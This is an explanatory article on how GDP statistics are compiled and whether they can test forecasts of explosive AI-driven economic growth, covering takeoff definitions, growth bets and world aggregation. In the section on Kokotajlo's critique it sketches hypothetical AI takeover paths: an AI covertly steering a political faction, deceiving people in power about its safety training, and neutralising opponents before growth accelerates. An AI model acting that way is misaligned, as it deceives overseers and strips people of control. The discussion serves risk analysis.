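# GDP statistics as a test of explosive economic growth

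## What GDP measures and what a doubling would look like

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services an economy produces in a period, usually a quarter or a year. Governments use it to plan budgets, central banks use it to set monetary policy, and economists use its growth rate as the standard measure of how fast an economy is expanding. World GDP, or gross world product, is the sum of national GDPs converted to a common unit.

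Many forecasts about advanced AI are claims about GDP. In some, the world economy doubles in four years, or in one. In others, it grows by 30% a year, which is about ten times the recent rate and the usual threshold for "explosive growth". Statistical agencies publish GDP on a fixed schedule, so the figures can be used to test these forecasts. The reliability of the test depends on what the agencies count and how they separate growth in output from changes in prices.

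### Final output and value added

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles US GDP statistics. *Fundamental Concepts* (2019), a chapter of its handbook, describes three ways to calculate GDP. Statisticians can add up what final buyers spend, the incomes that production generates, or the value each producer adds. In principle, all three methods give the same number.

For example, suppose a farmer grows wheat without buying anything and sells it to a miller for $100. The miller sells the flour to a baker for $250, and the baker sells bread to households for $600.

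| Producer | Sales | Intermediate inputs | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Miller | $250 | $100 | $150 |
| Baker | $600 | $250 | $350 |
| Total | $950 | $350 | $600 |

Total sales of $950 overstate what the three have produced because they include the wheat three times, once as wheat, again in the price of the flour, and again in the price of the bread. Wheat and flour are intermediate inputs, which businesses buy and use up in production. Value added is sales minus intermediate inputs, and it sums to $600, the amount households paid for the bread. The same $600 ends up as wages, profits or taxes. If the miller and the baker merged and produced the same amount of bread, total sales would drop to $700, while value added would stay at $600.

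The double counting is large in a real economy. BEA put US gross output, roughly the sales of all industries added together, at $29.2 trillion in 2012, when GDP was $16.3 trillion.

Some business purchases do count as final output. BEA treats anything that producers use for more than a year, such as an oven, as a fixed asset, and counts its purchase as investment. It has treated software this way since 1999 and research and development since 2013. This rule affects how any technology that businesses buy shows up in GDP. If the baker pays $50 for a year of bookkeeping, the bookkeeper's value added goes up by $50 and the baker's goes down by $50, so GDP changes only if the bakery's own output changes. If the baker pays an American firm $50 for software that will last several years, GDP rises by $50 at once.

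BEA also has to decide what counts as production. It leaves out housework and care within the family, as well as illegal trades, for which it has no usable data. It includes some services that nobody pays for, the largest being the rent that homeowners could have earned by letting their homes. It values government services that have no market price at what they cost to produce, so a public hospital that treats more patients on the same budget does not raise GDP at current prices. Capital gains are not counted, so if the share prices of AI companies doubled, GDP would not change until someone spent part of the gain on newly produced goods or services.

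The "gross" in GDP means that statisticians don't subtract the value that equipment loses as it wears out or becomes obsolete. Subtracting it gives net domestic product, which falls further below GDP when an economy invests heavily in machines that soon need replacing.

### The spending identity

Most news reports break GDP down by who does the spending:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

C is household consumption, I is private investment (equipment, buildings, new homes and additions to inventories), G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis gives the American values for the second quarter of 2018 in *How Do Imports Affect GDP?* (2018). In trillions of dollars, the sum is 13.88 + 3.58 + 3.50 + 2.57 − 3.12 = 20.41.

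Imports do not reduce GDP, though the minus sign in front of them leads many readers to think they do. The FRED Blog (2018) gives the example of a $30,000 imported car. A household's purchase adds $30,000 to C, and statisticians subtract the same amount through M because the car was not built in the country, so the net effect is zero. BEA's method is slightly more precise, and subtracts only what the car cost at the border. If that was $26,000, the $4,000 that the domestic dealer and haulier earned stays in GDP. Statisticians could in theory leave imports out from the start, but they would have to trace the origin of every purchase. As Noahpinion's *Imports do not subtract from GDP* explains, it is much easier to measure all spending first and subtract imports at the end.

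The imported car still counts in world GDP, because an imported good is part of the GDP of the country that made it. Federal Reserve Education's *Federal Reserve Economic Fundamentals* illustrates this with a Chinese mobile phone. For the world as a whole, exports and imports should cancel out. A country that builds up its industry with foreign machinery will therefore show less GDP growth than its investment spending suggests, and the rest will appear in its suppliers' GDP.

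### Nominal and real GDP

Nominal GDP, or current-dollar GDP, values output at the prices charged when it was produced. It can double because an economy produces twice as much or because prices double. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes, and people mean growth in real GDP when they talk about economic growth, including in forecasts about AI.

For a single product, it is simple to split a change in spending into changes in quantity and price. In an example from BEA's *Estimating Methods* (2023), shoppers buy 10 apples at $0.20 each in one year and 20 apples at $0.25 each in the next. The quantity doubles and the price rises by a quarter, so spending rises from $2 to $5, a factor of 2 × 1.25 = 2.5.

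Few businesses report their output in units as neat as apples. For most products BEA starts from sales in dollars and divides them by a deflator, a price index that stands at 100 in a chosen reference year. If sales come to $14 and the index is at 112, the arithmetic is

$14 ÷ (112 / 100) = $12.50

and $12.50 is what the same goods would have cost at the reference year's prices. BEA treats an improvement in quality as an increase in quantity, so the deflator should rise only when people pay more for the same thing. The agency then combines the separate products into one growth rate by chain-weighting, which uses prices from neighbouring periods as weights.

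Statisticians calculate real growth largely by subtracting their estimate of inflation from the growth in spending, so any error in that estimate produces an error of about the same size in real growth. If spending grows by 6% and the deflator shows prices rising by 3% when they have not changed, the agency will report real growth of about 3% when the true figure is 6%.

Recent American figures show how far nominal and real growth can diverge. For the second quarter of 2026, BEA (2026) estimated in August that nominal GDP had grown at an annual rate of 8.0% (one quarter's growth compounded over four) and real GDP at only 1.5%, an estimate it later raised to 2.2%. For the third quarter, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put nominal growth lower, at 6.2%, and real growth higher, at 4.3%.

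Deflation matters more than inflation for forecasts about AI. If total spending stayed flat while prices halved, real GDP would double but nominal GDP would not change. All of the measured growth would have to come from the deflator.

### The arithmetic of doubling

An economy that grows at a steady annual rate g is (1 + g)ᵀ times its starting size after T years. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for T gives the doubling time:

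T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Here g is a fraction, so 3% is 0.03. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives a good estimate of the doubling time in years for ordinary growth, but the estimate is poor at the rates considered here. At 100% a year, it gives 0.7 years instead of the correct one year.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Growth per quarter | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 0.5% | 1.2 times |
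| 3% | 23 years | 0.7% | 1.3 times |
| 18.9% | 4 years | 4.4% | 5.7 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 6.8% | 13.8 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 18.9% | 1,024 times |

The last column shows that "explosive growth" can describe very different outcomes. Over a decade, output grows almost fourteenfold at 30% a year and about a thousandfold if it doubles every year.

Readers of American statistics need one more conversion. The US publishes GDP every quarter, but BEA reports the growth as an annual rate, so that readers can compare a quarter with a full year. It divides the new quarter's level by the old one, raises the ratio to the fourth power and subtracts 1. In one set of BEA estimates, real GDP rose from $10,493.1 billion in the third quarter of 2003 to $10,597.1 billion in the fourth. The ratio is 1.0099, or growth of 1.0% in the quarter. To the fourth power it is 1.0402, so the headline figure was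 4.0%. (The levels are at annual rates too, but there BEA simply multiplies the quarter's output by four.)

A four-year doubling requires growth of about 4.4% a quarter, which BEA would report as an annualized 18.9%. A one-year doubling requires about 18.9% a quarter, which BEA would report as 100%. A reader who mistakes a quarterly 18.9% for an annual one, or the reverse, will therefore get the doubling time wrong by a factor of four. The mistake is easy to make because many other countries headline the quarterly change without annualizing it.

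If it lasted, the 4.3% annualized growth of the third quarter of 2026 would double GDP in about 16 years. But growth varies widely from quarter to quarter. BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026) lists annualized real growth of 4.4% in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.5% in the fourth, which would imply doubling times of 16 and 139 years for much the same economy. Annualizing compounds a quarter's growth as if it continued for a year, so a one-off jump looks bigger. BEA avoids annual rates for volatile series such as corporate profits because they "may be misleading". A four-year doubling requires sixteen quarters that average 4.4% growth per quarter, before annualizing, and one quarter at that pace is weak evidence that fifteen more will follow.

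Calendar-year figures, by contrast, understate a sudden acceleration. If an economy with flat output of 100 a quarter starts doubling its output every year from January, its next four quarters come to roughly 119, 141, 168 and 200. By December it is producing at twice the old rate, but the year's total is only 57% higher than the year before. Annual growth would not reach 100% until the second year.

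### Who compiles the figures

National statistical offices compile their own countries' accounts, and no world agency measures output directly. In the US, BEA compiles the accounts and takes most of its price indexes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Before the 1930s, the American government had only fragmentary data on the economy, according to BEA's *Introduction* (2022). Because of the Depression, it commissioned the economist Simon Kuznets to estimate national income. His first estimates, covering 1929 to 1932, went to the Senate in 1934. Monthly income figures followed in 1938 and immediately showed an 11% fall between August 1937 and March 1938, which annual statistics could not have tracked. Wartime planners then needed to know what the economy could produce as well as what people earned, and annual estimates of total spending began in 1942.

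Countries follow a common set of guidelines, the System of National Accounts (SNA), which grew out of a 1947 report by the British economist Richard Stone. The current edition, the United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025*, is the sixth. It keeps the basic framework of the 2008 edition and adds guidance on digitalisation and other subjects. In June 2025 the UN Economic and Social Council recommended that member states consider it as the international standard, which leaves them free to adopt it at their own pace. BEA says its policy is to follow the SNA's guidelines as far as is feasible.

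Comparing GDP with gross domestic income gives a rough idea of how precise the estimates are. The two should be equal, but BEA estimates them from different sources, and the results never quite match. In the August 2026 estimates for the second quarter, real GDP grew by 1.5% and real gross domestic income by 2.2%. That gap of 0.7 percentage points matters a lot for judging whether the economy is slowing, but it would hardly matter for telling 3% growth from 30%.

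Agreement between the two sides does not rule out an error in the deflator, which would distort both because BEA has no separate measure of prices for incomes. Such an error could make a test of explosive growth fail, and so could several other problems. The figures may come too late or be revised, the weight on the fastest-growing part of the economy may shrink as its prices fall, the price indexes may mismeasure changes in quality, and some new output may never enter the accounts.

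## The claims that are stated in terms of GDP

Much of the debate about AI and economic growth relies on a few definitions that researchers proposed between 2018 and 2023. They all use world GDP but set different thresholds. Some are used to predict that growth will pass a certain rate by a certain date. Others use growth to measure how powerful an AI system is, or how quickly AI changes the world.

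### Christiano's slow takeoff

AI Impacts, a research group, describes "takeoff" as the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed distinguishing slow takeoff from fast by whether world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. If it does, takeoff is slow. He expected the same pattern at other speeds, with an eight-year doubling before the first two-year one. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense could still be fast by the standard of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries.

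A four-year doubling requires average growth of 18.9% a year. GDP statistics would confirm a slow takeoff if they showed such a doubling before the start of any year of 100% growth, and would refute it if they showed a year of 100% growth with no earlier four-year doubling. If neither happens, the definition doesn't settle the question, and forecasters may have read it differently. In April 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a slow takeoff at 57% in *Will there be a complete 4 year interval* (2018), a question due to resolve in 2050. Six months later, the site's page for *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) listed a 43% chance of any four-year doubling before 2050. Unless opinion had shifted, many users probably answered the first question as if a one-year doubling were sure to come eventually.

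Christiano chose output because he considered it a good indicator of AI's other large effects, including military advantages. He reasoned that people can build a cruder version of a technology sooner than the finished one, and that a cruder version of very powerful AI would have almost as much impact. AI that could produce 50% annual growth would therefore arrive before AI that could produce 100%, probably by some years. If he is right, the most powerful systems will appear in a world that is already changing fast, and governments will have had some warning. In the fast takeoff he was arguing against, growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period at 30%. The historical record mostly fits the slow pattern, and AI Impacts found no exception to it after about 3000 BC.

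### Why a slow takeoff could look sudden

Christiano later used a simple model to explain how his definition works. In the model, AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. The table compares two cases in which human output stays at 1. AI output starts at 1/81 and triples every year in the first case, and starts at 1/512 and quadruples every year in the second.

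| End of year | Total output, AI tripling | Growth in the year | Total output, AI quadrupling | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.012 | | 1.002 | |
| 1 | 1.037 | 2.4% | 1.008 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 1.111 | 7.1% | 1.031 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 1.333 | 20% | 1.125 | 9.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 1.5 | 33% |
| 5 | 4 | 100% | 3 | 100% |

When AI output triples every year, the total goes from about 1.01 to 2 in four years, and from 2 to 4 in the fifth. (The four-year increase is a factor of 1.98, but growth in human output of about 0.6% a year would make it a full doubling.) This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. Yet at the end of the second year an economist would have seen only one unusually good year, and three years later the economy would be 3.6 times as large.

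When AI output quadruples each year, total output rises by only half in the four years before the year in which it doubles, so the takeoff counts as fast. In this model, the dividing line is roughly a tripling of AI output each year. People living through the two paths would not notice much difference, since growth on the second lags the first by about a year until both reach 100%.

The model leaves out complementarity, which economists define as AI and people producing more together than the sum of what each could produce alone. Christiano thinks that even modest complementarity would slow takeoff considerably, because weak AI would add to output earlier. Others expect so little complementarity that they ignore it. Whether takeoff counts as fast also depends on how one values AI research relative to other work, and Christiano thought it fairly likely that some ways of measuring output would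 show a fast takeoff while other plausible ways showed a slow one. He originally gave a fast takeoff a 30% chance and later 40–50%, but almost all of that probability was on cases close to the boundary between fast and slow. In those cases, a modest error in measured GDP could change how the takeoff is classified.

### Growth ten times as fast

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defined "transformative AI" by its effect on economic growth. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* quotes the definition as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Recent growth has been 2–3% a year, so this means 20–30%. In a draft report, Cotra put the chance of such AI at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100.

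GDP figures could confirm that AI is transformative in this sense, but they could not easily show that it isn't, because Cotra's threshold depends on what AI could do to the economy and GDP measures only what happens. If regulators banned a system, or its owners kept it secret, world growth could stay at 3% even though the system met the definition.

Tom Davidson, one of Cotra's colleagues, estimated in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) that the probability of explosive growth, meaning more than 30% a year, is more than 10% by 2100. He multiplied a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a more than one-third chance that it then causes explosive growth. His main argument is that AI could remove a limit on growth. An economy can use its output to build more machines, but not more workers. If AI systems could replace workers in nearly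 every job, more output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce still more output.

Davidson's companion post, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), illustrates the pace with two examples. At ten times the speed, the electrification of Britain and the United States, which lasted from about 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years. The spread of mobile phones, from the first commercial model in 1983 to 3.5 billion smartphone users in 2021, would have taken about four years.

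One year of growth above 30% would be strong evidence for Davidson's claim, though he means an economy that doubles every two or three years. Nothing can refute the claim before 2100, but GDP figures can make it less likely sooner. In 2021, Davidson took the lack of any acceleration in economic data as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would come within about twenty years. He also reported a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in GDP per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100. The organisers had not asked them about AI or extreme outcomes.

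Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use the same 30% threshold but define it more carefully. Real world GDP in some year must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. The comparison with the previous peak rules out recoveries. If a disaster cut world GDP by 30% and it recovered the following year, growth in that year would be 43%, even though GDP had only returned to its old level. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

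In these claims, output means the figures that statistical agencies produce under conditions at least as good as those in today's richest economies, which includes counting new products and sampling often enough. This condition is reasonable because the answer shouldn't depend on an underfunded statistics office. But it also gives supporters of the hypothesis a way to dismiss contrary evidence. If official growth peaked at 20%, they could argue that the agencies had missed too many new products for the result to count.

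David Roodman, another Open Philanthropy researcher, extrapolated world GDP from estimates going back to 10,000 BC. Growth has sped up over that period, and a curve on which it keeps speeding up fits the data well. In simplified form, the growth rate rises with output Y:

dY/dt = aY¹⁺ᵇ, with a and b above zero

The solution is Y = [ab(T − t)]^(−1/b), which becomes infinite at a finite date T. The growth rate is 1/[b(T − t)], so it doubles each time the number of years left until T halves. Roodman's full model includes randomness and produces a range of paths, and the median date at which Y becomes infinite is 2047.

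Output cannot become infinite, so nobody can test the date itself, but we can test for the acceleration that should precede it. On the simplified curve with T at 2047, the growth rate in 2037 would be twice the rate in 2027, and it would double again by 2042. If world growth is still near 3% in the late 2030s, the world will be far from the median path. Davidson argues that the old trend ended around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier, so extra output stopped leading to extra people. He would trust the extrapolation only if AI systems could take the place of those extra people as workers.

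### Growth figures in recent forecasts

More recent statements tend to have shorter horizons and looser wording. On 18 September 2026, Elon Musk posted a guess that AI would roughly double US growth in 2027, from about 2% to about 4%, and "maybe even more". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026) reproduces the post. This prediction is one of the easier ones to check, because BEA will publish a first figure for 2027 early in 2028. Musk did not specify whether he meant growth from the 2026 average to the 2027 average, or from the fourth quarter of 2026 to the fourth quarter of 2027. A single quarter at 4% would prove little, because growth varies so widely from quarter to quarter.

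*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, by the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026), collects several larger numbers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in the New York Times in February 2026 that AI could push growth to something like 10–15% a year. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, told people on X to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas interpret this as growth of 100% a year, but the words they quote don't specify how long each doubling would take. Two doublings over the decade would require growth of only 15% a year.

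Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, published in September 2026, also has a formal model. It presents three scenarios as possibilities, not forecasts. In the extreme scenario, annual US growth reaches 15%. (Anthropic gives the doubling time as 4.5 years, though at a steady 15% it would be just under five.) GDP in that scenario is $44.4 trillion in 2030 at 2025 prices, compared with $36.3 trillion in the "substantial" scenario and $34.1 trillion in the "modest" one. The official figure for 2030 should easily separate the extreme scenario from the other two, which will be harder to tell apart because they differ by about 6%.

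Moll and Imas think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. They suggest first estimating how much richer the economy will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate. Doubling the economy in that time requires growth of 4.7% a year, which most people would call a boom, while a tenfold increase requires 16.6%.

Many economists' forecasts are of how much AI will add to growth, and these are harder to test than forecasts of growth itself. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists them as "excess growth", with 1.5 percentage points a year for a 2023 forecast from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 for one by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. BEA cannot measure how fast the US economy would have grown without AI. If actual growth stays at 2%, the Goldman Sachs forecast could still be right, because growth might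 otherwise have fallen to 0.5%. Forecasts of 30% growth mostly avoid this problem, since few people would attribute such growth to anything other than AI.

### Could the decisive events come before growth?

Christiano's choice of output assumes that growth is a good guide to the other effects of AI. In 2020, Kokotajlo argued that it is a poor one. He thinks the date that matters to people trying to reduce the risks of AI is the "point of no return", when they lose most of their ability to affect the outcome. Advances in AI would cause both the point of no return and faster growth, but different advances might cause each, with different delays, so there is no strong reason to expect the two at the same time.

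Kokotajlo sketches several ways the point of no return could come before economic growth accelerates. An AI system that secretly guides a political faction might be worth running at a million dollars a day, whereas AI has to be cheaper than human workers before it can speed up the whole economy. Companies need years to design products, test them and build factories, but power can be seized faster, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI system with bad goals might only have to persuade people in power that its safety training had worked, despite objections from a small group of researchers.

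Other examples involve people using AI against each other. Rival superpowers could keep their best systems off the market. Persuasion tools could damage public debate so badly that societies can no longer agree on safety measures. Kokotajlo also notes that dozens of actors can already cause an existential catastrophe, but none can make the world economy grow noticeably faster.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world GDP did not pick up much until around 1850. Anyone watching only world GDP would have missed one of the largest shifts of power in history. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy, and he later wrote that he took seriously an objection Christiano had raised to it.

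Kokotajlo also describes a takeoff that Christiano's test would count as slow, although people lost control near the start. Suppose the first human-level AI costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. That is too expensive to transform the economy, but the system is clever enough to neutralise its opponents. Growth then rises gradually as costs fall, and world GDP doubles in four years before it doubles in one. In the opposite case, people get plenty of warning from weaker AI, but slow adoption holds back growth until it jumps from 3% to 300%. Kokotajlo would rather define a slow takeoff by factors such as whether small failures come before catastrophic ones and whether many groups are developing advanced AI, though he admits that this definition lacks precise criteria.

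According to Kokotajlo, Christiano was not persuaded and still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. Christiano argued that companies will develop AI products much faster than earlier products, so each generation of AI could affect the economy in the months or years before a much better one replaces it. A commenter on the essay countered that steam engines and electric dynamos required costly reorganisation before they raised productivity, and that a major new technology can even reduce output at first. Another reader noted that an AI system might take its most important actions without paying anyone, so those actions would not appear in GDP.

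Some replies proposed better indicators. A reader of the EA Forum version, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, suggested watching the share prices of companies such as Google, which could rise as soon as investors expected large profits from AI. Another option is to track GDP in the leading countries instead of the world. If a country with a quarter of world output doubled its GDP in a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, world GDP would rise by only 27%, just short of the threshold for explosive growth. National figures would show the acceleration much more clearly, but they would still miss a political or military takeover that happened before any country's growth changed.

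Forecasters disagree widely about whether very fast growth will come before or after artificial general intelligence (AGI). In October 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was that world GDP would first be 25% higher than in any previous year about 3.4 years after AGI was developed, with a published range from 1.6 years before AGI to almost 14 years after it. GDP can still be a good test of claims about growth despite Kokotajlo's objection, but the objection does mean that ordinary growth figures are weak evidence that AI is not yet dangerous. Some people who expect a fast takeoff think growth will look normal until a catastrophe that leaves nobody to record GDP.

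### What a forecast has to specify

A growth forecast needs precise terms, because two people can agree on the data and still disagree about who won a bet on it. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), which Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill negotiated in public that August, MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak by the end of 2033. He and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho, so both sides would break even on average if the chance of such growth were 20%.

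The parties chose one BEA series as their source. BEA has already adjusted it for inflation using its own price index, so the choice also settles the price basis. The parties compare each quarter with the highest quarter at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession would not count. They also agreed to count only humans in the population, in case official statistics someday include AI systems.

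BEA revises its figures, so the parties also had to decide which release would count. MacAskill's side wins as soon as any BEA release shows a qualifying quarter, and later revisions don't change the result. If BEA reports growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for its third estimate of that quarter. A first estimate of 16% would therefore settle the bet even if BEA later cut it to 12%. Moll's side wins if no quarter has qualified when BEA first publishes figures for the end of 2033, probably in early 2034. A neutral arbiter decides any dispute, for example if BEA abandons the series.

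A bet on world GDP needs more rules. Matthew Barnett's prediction-market question *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* asks whether world output will exceed 130% of its previous peak in any year before 2043.

| Item | Moll and MacAskill's bet | Barnett's question |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One BEA series | World Bank, IMF, UN or another credible institution |
| Price basis | BEA's GDP price index | Adjusted for inflation, with no index named |
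| Currency conversion | Not needed | Not specified |
| Vintage | Any release, or the third estimate in close cases | Not specified |
| Deadline | First estimate for the fourth quarter of 2033 | Any year before 2043, with no publication date |

Barnett's rules don't specify how to convert currencies, and this could decide the result. A country's weight in the world total depends on whether statisticians convert its output at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity, which equalises the cost of a common basket of goods. If China were the first country to grow explosively, one institution might report world growth of 32% and another 27%. One qualifying figure is enough for a "yes", although Barnett reserves the right to exclude sources he finds unreliable.

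Barnett also has a bet with Ted Sanders that depends less on price indexes. Bryan Caplan's post *Explosive Growth Bet* describes the bet, which is on whether either real world GDP or world primary energy consumption will rise above 130% of its previous peak by January 2043. Statisticians can add up energy use without a deflator or an exchange rate, but an economy could also grow quickly by using energy more efficiently.

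## How national figures become a world total

Growth figures for Barnett's question can come from either the International Monetary Fund (IMF) or the World Bank, but the two publish different figures. The IMF put growth in 2025 at 3.5%, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). The World Bank expected 2.7%, according to NL4WorldBank's *Global economic resilience masks an uneven growth outlook*. Both start from much the same national statistics, and most of the gap comes from how they weight each country.

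### Weights and exchange rates

The IMF builds its world figure from country figures. A team for each country takes real growth from the national statistical office and fills any gaps with its own estimates. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) covers 197 economies. Cuba and North Korea are missing because they are not IMF members, and Syria has had no figures since 2011. Some of the national data are rough, and IMF staff estimated most of Venezuela's for 2018 to 2025. India's accounting year runs from April to March, so its growth rate covers a different twelve months from the US rate.

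The IMF then takes a weighted average:

world growth = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

Here g is a country's real growth rate and w is its share of world GDP. To work out the shares, the IMF must express every country's GDP in a common unit, which it can do in two ways.

Suppose a haircut costs $20 in the United States and 400 rupees in India, and a dollar trades for 80 rupees. The Indian haircut is worth $5 at the market exchange rate but $20 at purchasing power parity (PPP), which values the same service equally in both countries. Haircuts, rents and other things that countries don't trade are usually cheaper in poorer countries, so those countries have a larger share of world GDP at PPP than at market exchange rates.

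The IMF uses PPP weights for its headline figure. The conversion rates come from the International Comparison Program, which surveys prices around the world every few years and published its 2021 results in May 2024. Between surveys, the IMF adjusts each rate for the difference between the country's inflation and US inflation, according to the FAQ for its *World Economic Outlook (WEO)*. If prices rise by 5% in India and 3% in the United States, the number of rupees per PPP dollar goes up by about 2%.

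The IMF also publishes world growth at market exchange rates, with weights based on each country's GDP in dollars, averaged over three years. The World Bank uses market rates too. Its *Global Economic Prospects, June 2022* (2022) values GDP at the average prices and exchange rates of 2010–19, so a currency swing today doesn't change the weights.

In both April and October 2026, the IMF forecast PPP-weighted world growth of 3.1% for 2026. The growth tables in its *Statistical Appendix* (2026) give the April equivalent at market exchange rates as 2.6%. The PPP figure has been 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points higher than the market-rate figure in every year since 2018, mainly because poorer countries have grown faster than rich ones. A gap of that size would hardly matter for a forecast of 30% growth if every country sped up together, but the gap could become much larger if only a few did.

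The same tables give world output in current dollars, so the totals are not adjusted for inflation. At PPP, world output rose 11%, from $157.1 trillion in 2021 to $174.4 trillion in 2022. Real growth that year was 3.8%, and nearly all the rest was American inflation. A bet on "world GDP in PPP dollars" that didn't specify constant prices could pay out because of inflation.

### A boom in a few countries

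Suppose the countries that produce the most advanced AI grow by 30% in a year and all the others grow by 3%. If the fast growers have a share s of world GDP, world growth is

3% + s × 27%

The table applies this to 2025 shares. The PPP shares come from the IMF. The market-rate shares are approximate. Each is the economy's GDP in dollars (about $31 trillion for the United States, $19.5 trillion for China and $17.5 trillion for the euro area) divided by the IMF's world total of $118 trillion.

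| Growing by 30% | Share at PPP | World growth at PPP | Share at market rates | World growth at market rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.6% | 6.9% | 26% | 10.0% |
| China | 19.6% | 8.3% | 17% | 7.6% |
| United States and China | 34.2% | 12.2% | 43% | 14.6% |
| United States, China and euro area | 45.6% | 15.3% | 58% | 18.7% |

If only the United States grows at 30%, world growth is 3 percentage points higher at market rates than at PPP, whereas if only China does, it is slightly higher at PPP. Even if all three economies grow at 30%, world growth stays just below the 18.9% a year needed to double output in four years. For world growth to reach 30% while other countries stay at 3%, the United States would have to grow by 188% in a year at PPP weights, or by 107% at market-rate weights.

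World growth has already become concentrated, even at ordinary rates. The IMF counts 32 countries that together account for 95% of world growth, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) reports that in the first quarter of that year, Taiwan, South Korea, Thailand and Malaysia, the four largest net exporters of AI hardware, beat the IMF's growth forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points at an annual rate. South Korea grew at 7.5%, compared with a forecast of 1.8%. World growth was 3.0%, only 0.3 points above the forecast.

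The dilution weakens over time because a fast-growing country makes up a rising share of world GDP. If the United States grew by 30% every year and everyone else by 3%, the American share of world GDP at PPP would rise from 14.6% to 35% after five years and 64% after ten. World growth would go from 6.9% in the first year to 12.6% in the sixth and 20% in the eleventh. The world figure alone would show a decade of steady acceleration, even though American growth had jumped once and then stayed constant.

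How fast a country's weight changes depends on the method. Between price surveys, the IMF's inflation adjustment makes a country's PPP share follow its real growth, while its market-rate share follows the dollar value of its output. If AI made American output grow 30% a year, but prices fell so far that its dollar value barely changed, the American weight would rise at PPP and stay roughly flat at market rates. World growth would stay near 10% a year at market rates and climb at PPP. Even if the dollar value rose, the three-year average would delay the effect on the market-rate weights.

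National figures avoid the problem of weights, but they have weaknesses of their own.

### Jumps in GDP without a jump in production

In July 2016, Ireland's Central Statistics Office reported that real GDP had grown by 26.3% in 2015. Its estimate a few months earlier had been 7.8%, and later revisions left the figure at around 25%. Household consumption rose by only about 4.5% that year, and employment by a few per cent.

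Most of the jump came from multinationals moving intellectual property to Ireland, and some came from aircraft-leasing firms moving their fleets onto Irish books. Buying a patent from abroad does not raise GDP, because the patent counts as an import, but its later earnings count as Irish output. For example, an Irish subsidiary that owns a product's design can pay a factory in China to make the product and then sell it in Germany. Because the subsidiary owns the goods throughout, the sale counts as an Irish export even though the goods never enter Ireland. The office could not name companies for confidentiality reasons, but economists traced much of the jump to Apple.

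Patents and aircraft also lose value quickly, and the income that merely covers this depreciation stays in Irish GDP.

Ireland's usual alternative to GDP was gross national income (GNI), which subtracts profits that belong to foreign owners and adds what residents earn abroad. GNI only partly solved the problem, because it still includes the income that covers depreciation, as well as the profits of foreign companies that moved their headquarters to Ireland and kept their foreign shareholders. A review group chaired by the governor of the central bank therefore recommended a modified version, GNI*, which excludes the retained profits of relocated headquarters and the depreciation on leased aircraft and on imported intellectual property. The statistics office began publishing it in 2017. For 2016, GNI* was €189 billion, about a third less than GDP of €276 billion.

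The distortion has continued. The IMF lists Irish growth of 16.3% in 2021, −2.5% in 2023 and 12.3% in 2025. The distortion can also affect figures for much larger areas. In July 2026, the IMF cut its forecast for euro area growth that year from 1.1% to 0.9%, partly because of a weak first quarter "driven largely by Ireland".

In April 2014, Nigeria's National Bureau of Statistics changed the base year of its GDP accounts from 1990 to 2010, a process known as rebasing. The old accounts weighted each industry roughly by its importance in 1990, when Nigeria had hardly any telephones and its film industry barely existed. The new accounts raised GDP for 2013 from about 42 trillion naira to about 80 trillion, an increase of 89%, although the country had produced nothing extra. The revision made Nigeria Africa's largest economy, ahead of South Africa. More recently, Nigeria moved its base year to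 2019, which raised GDP for that year by another 40.8%. The IMF lists the digital economy among the activities that the previous accounts had missed.

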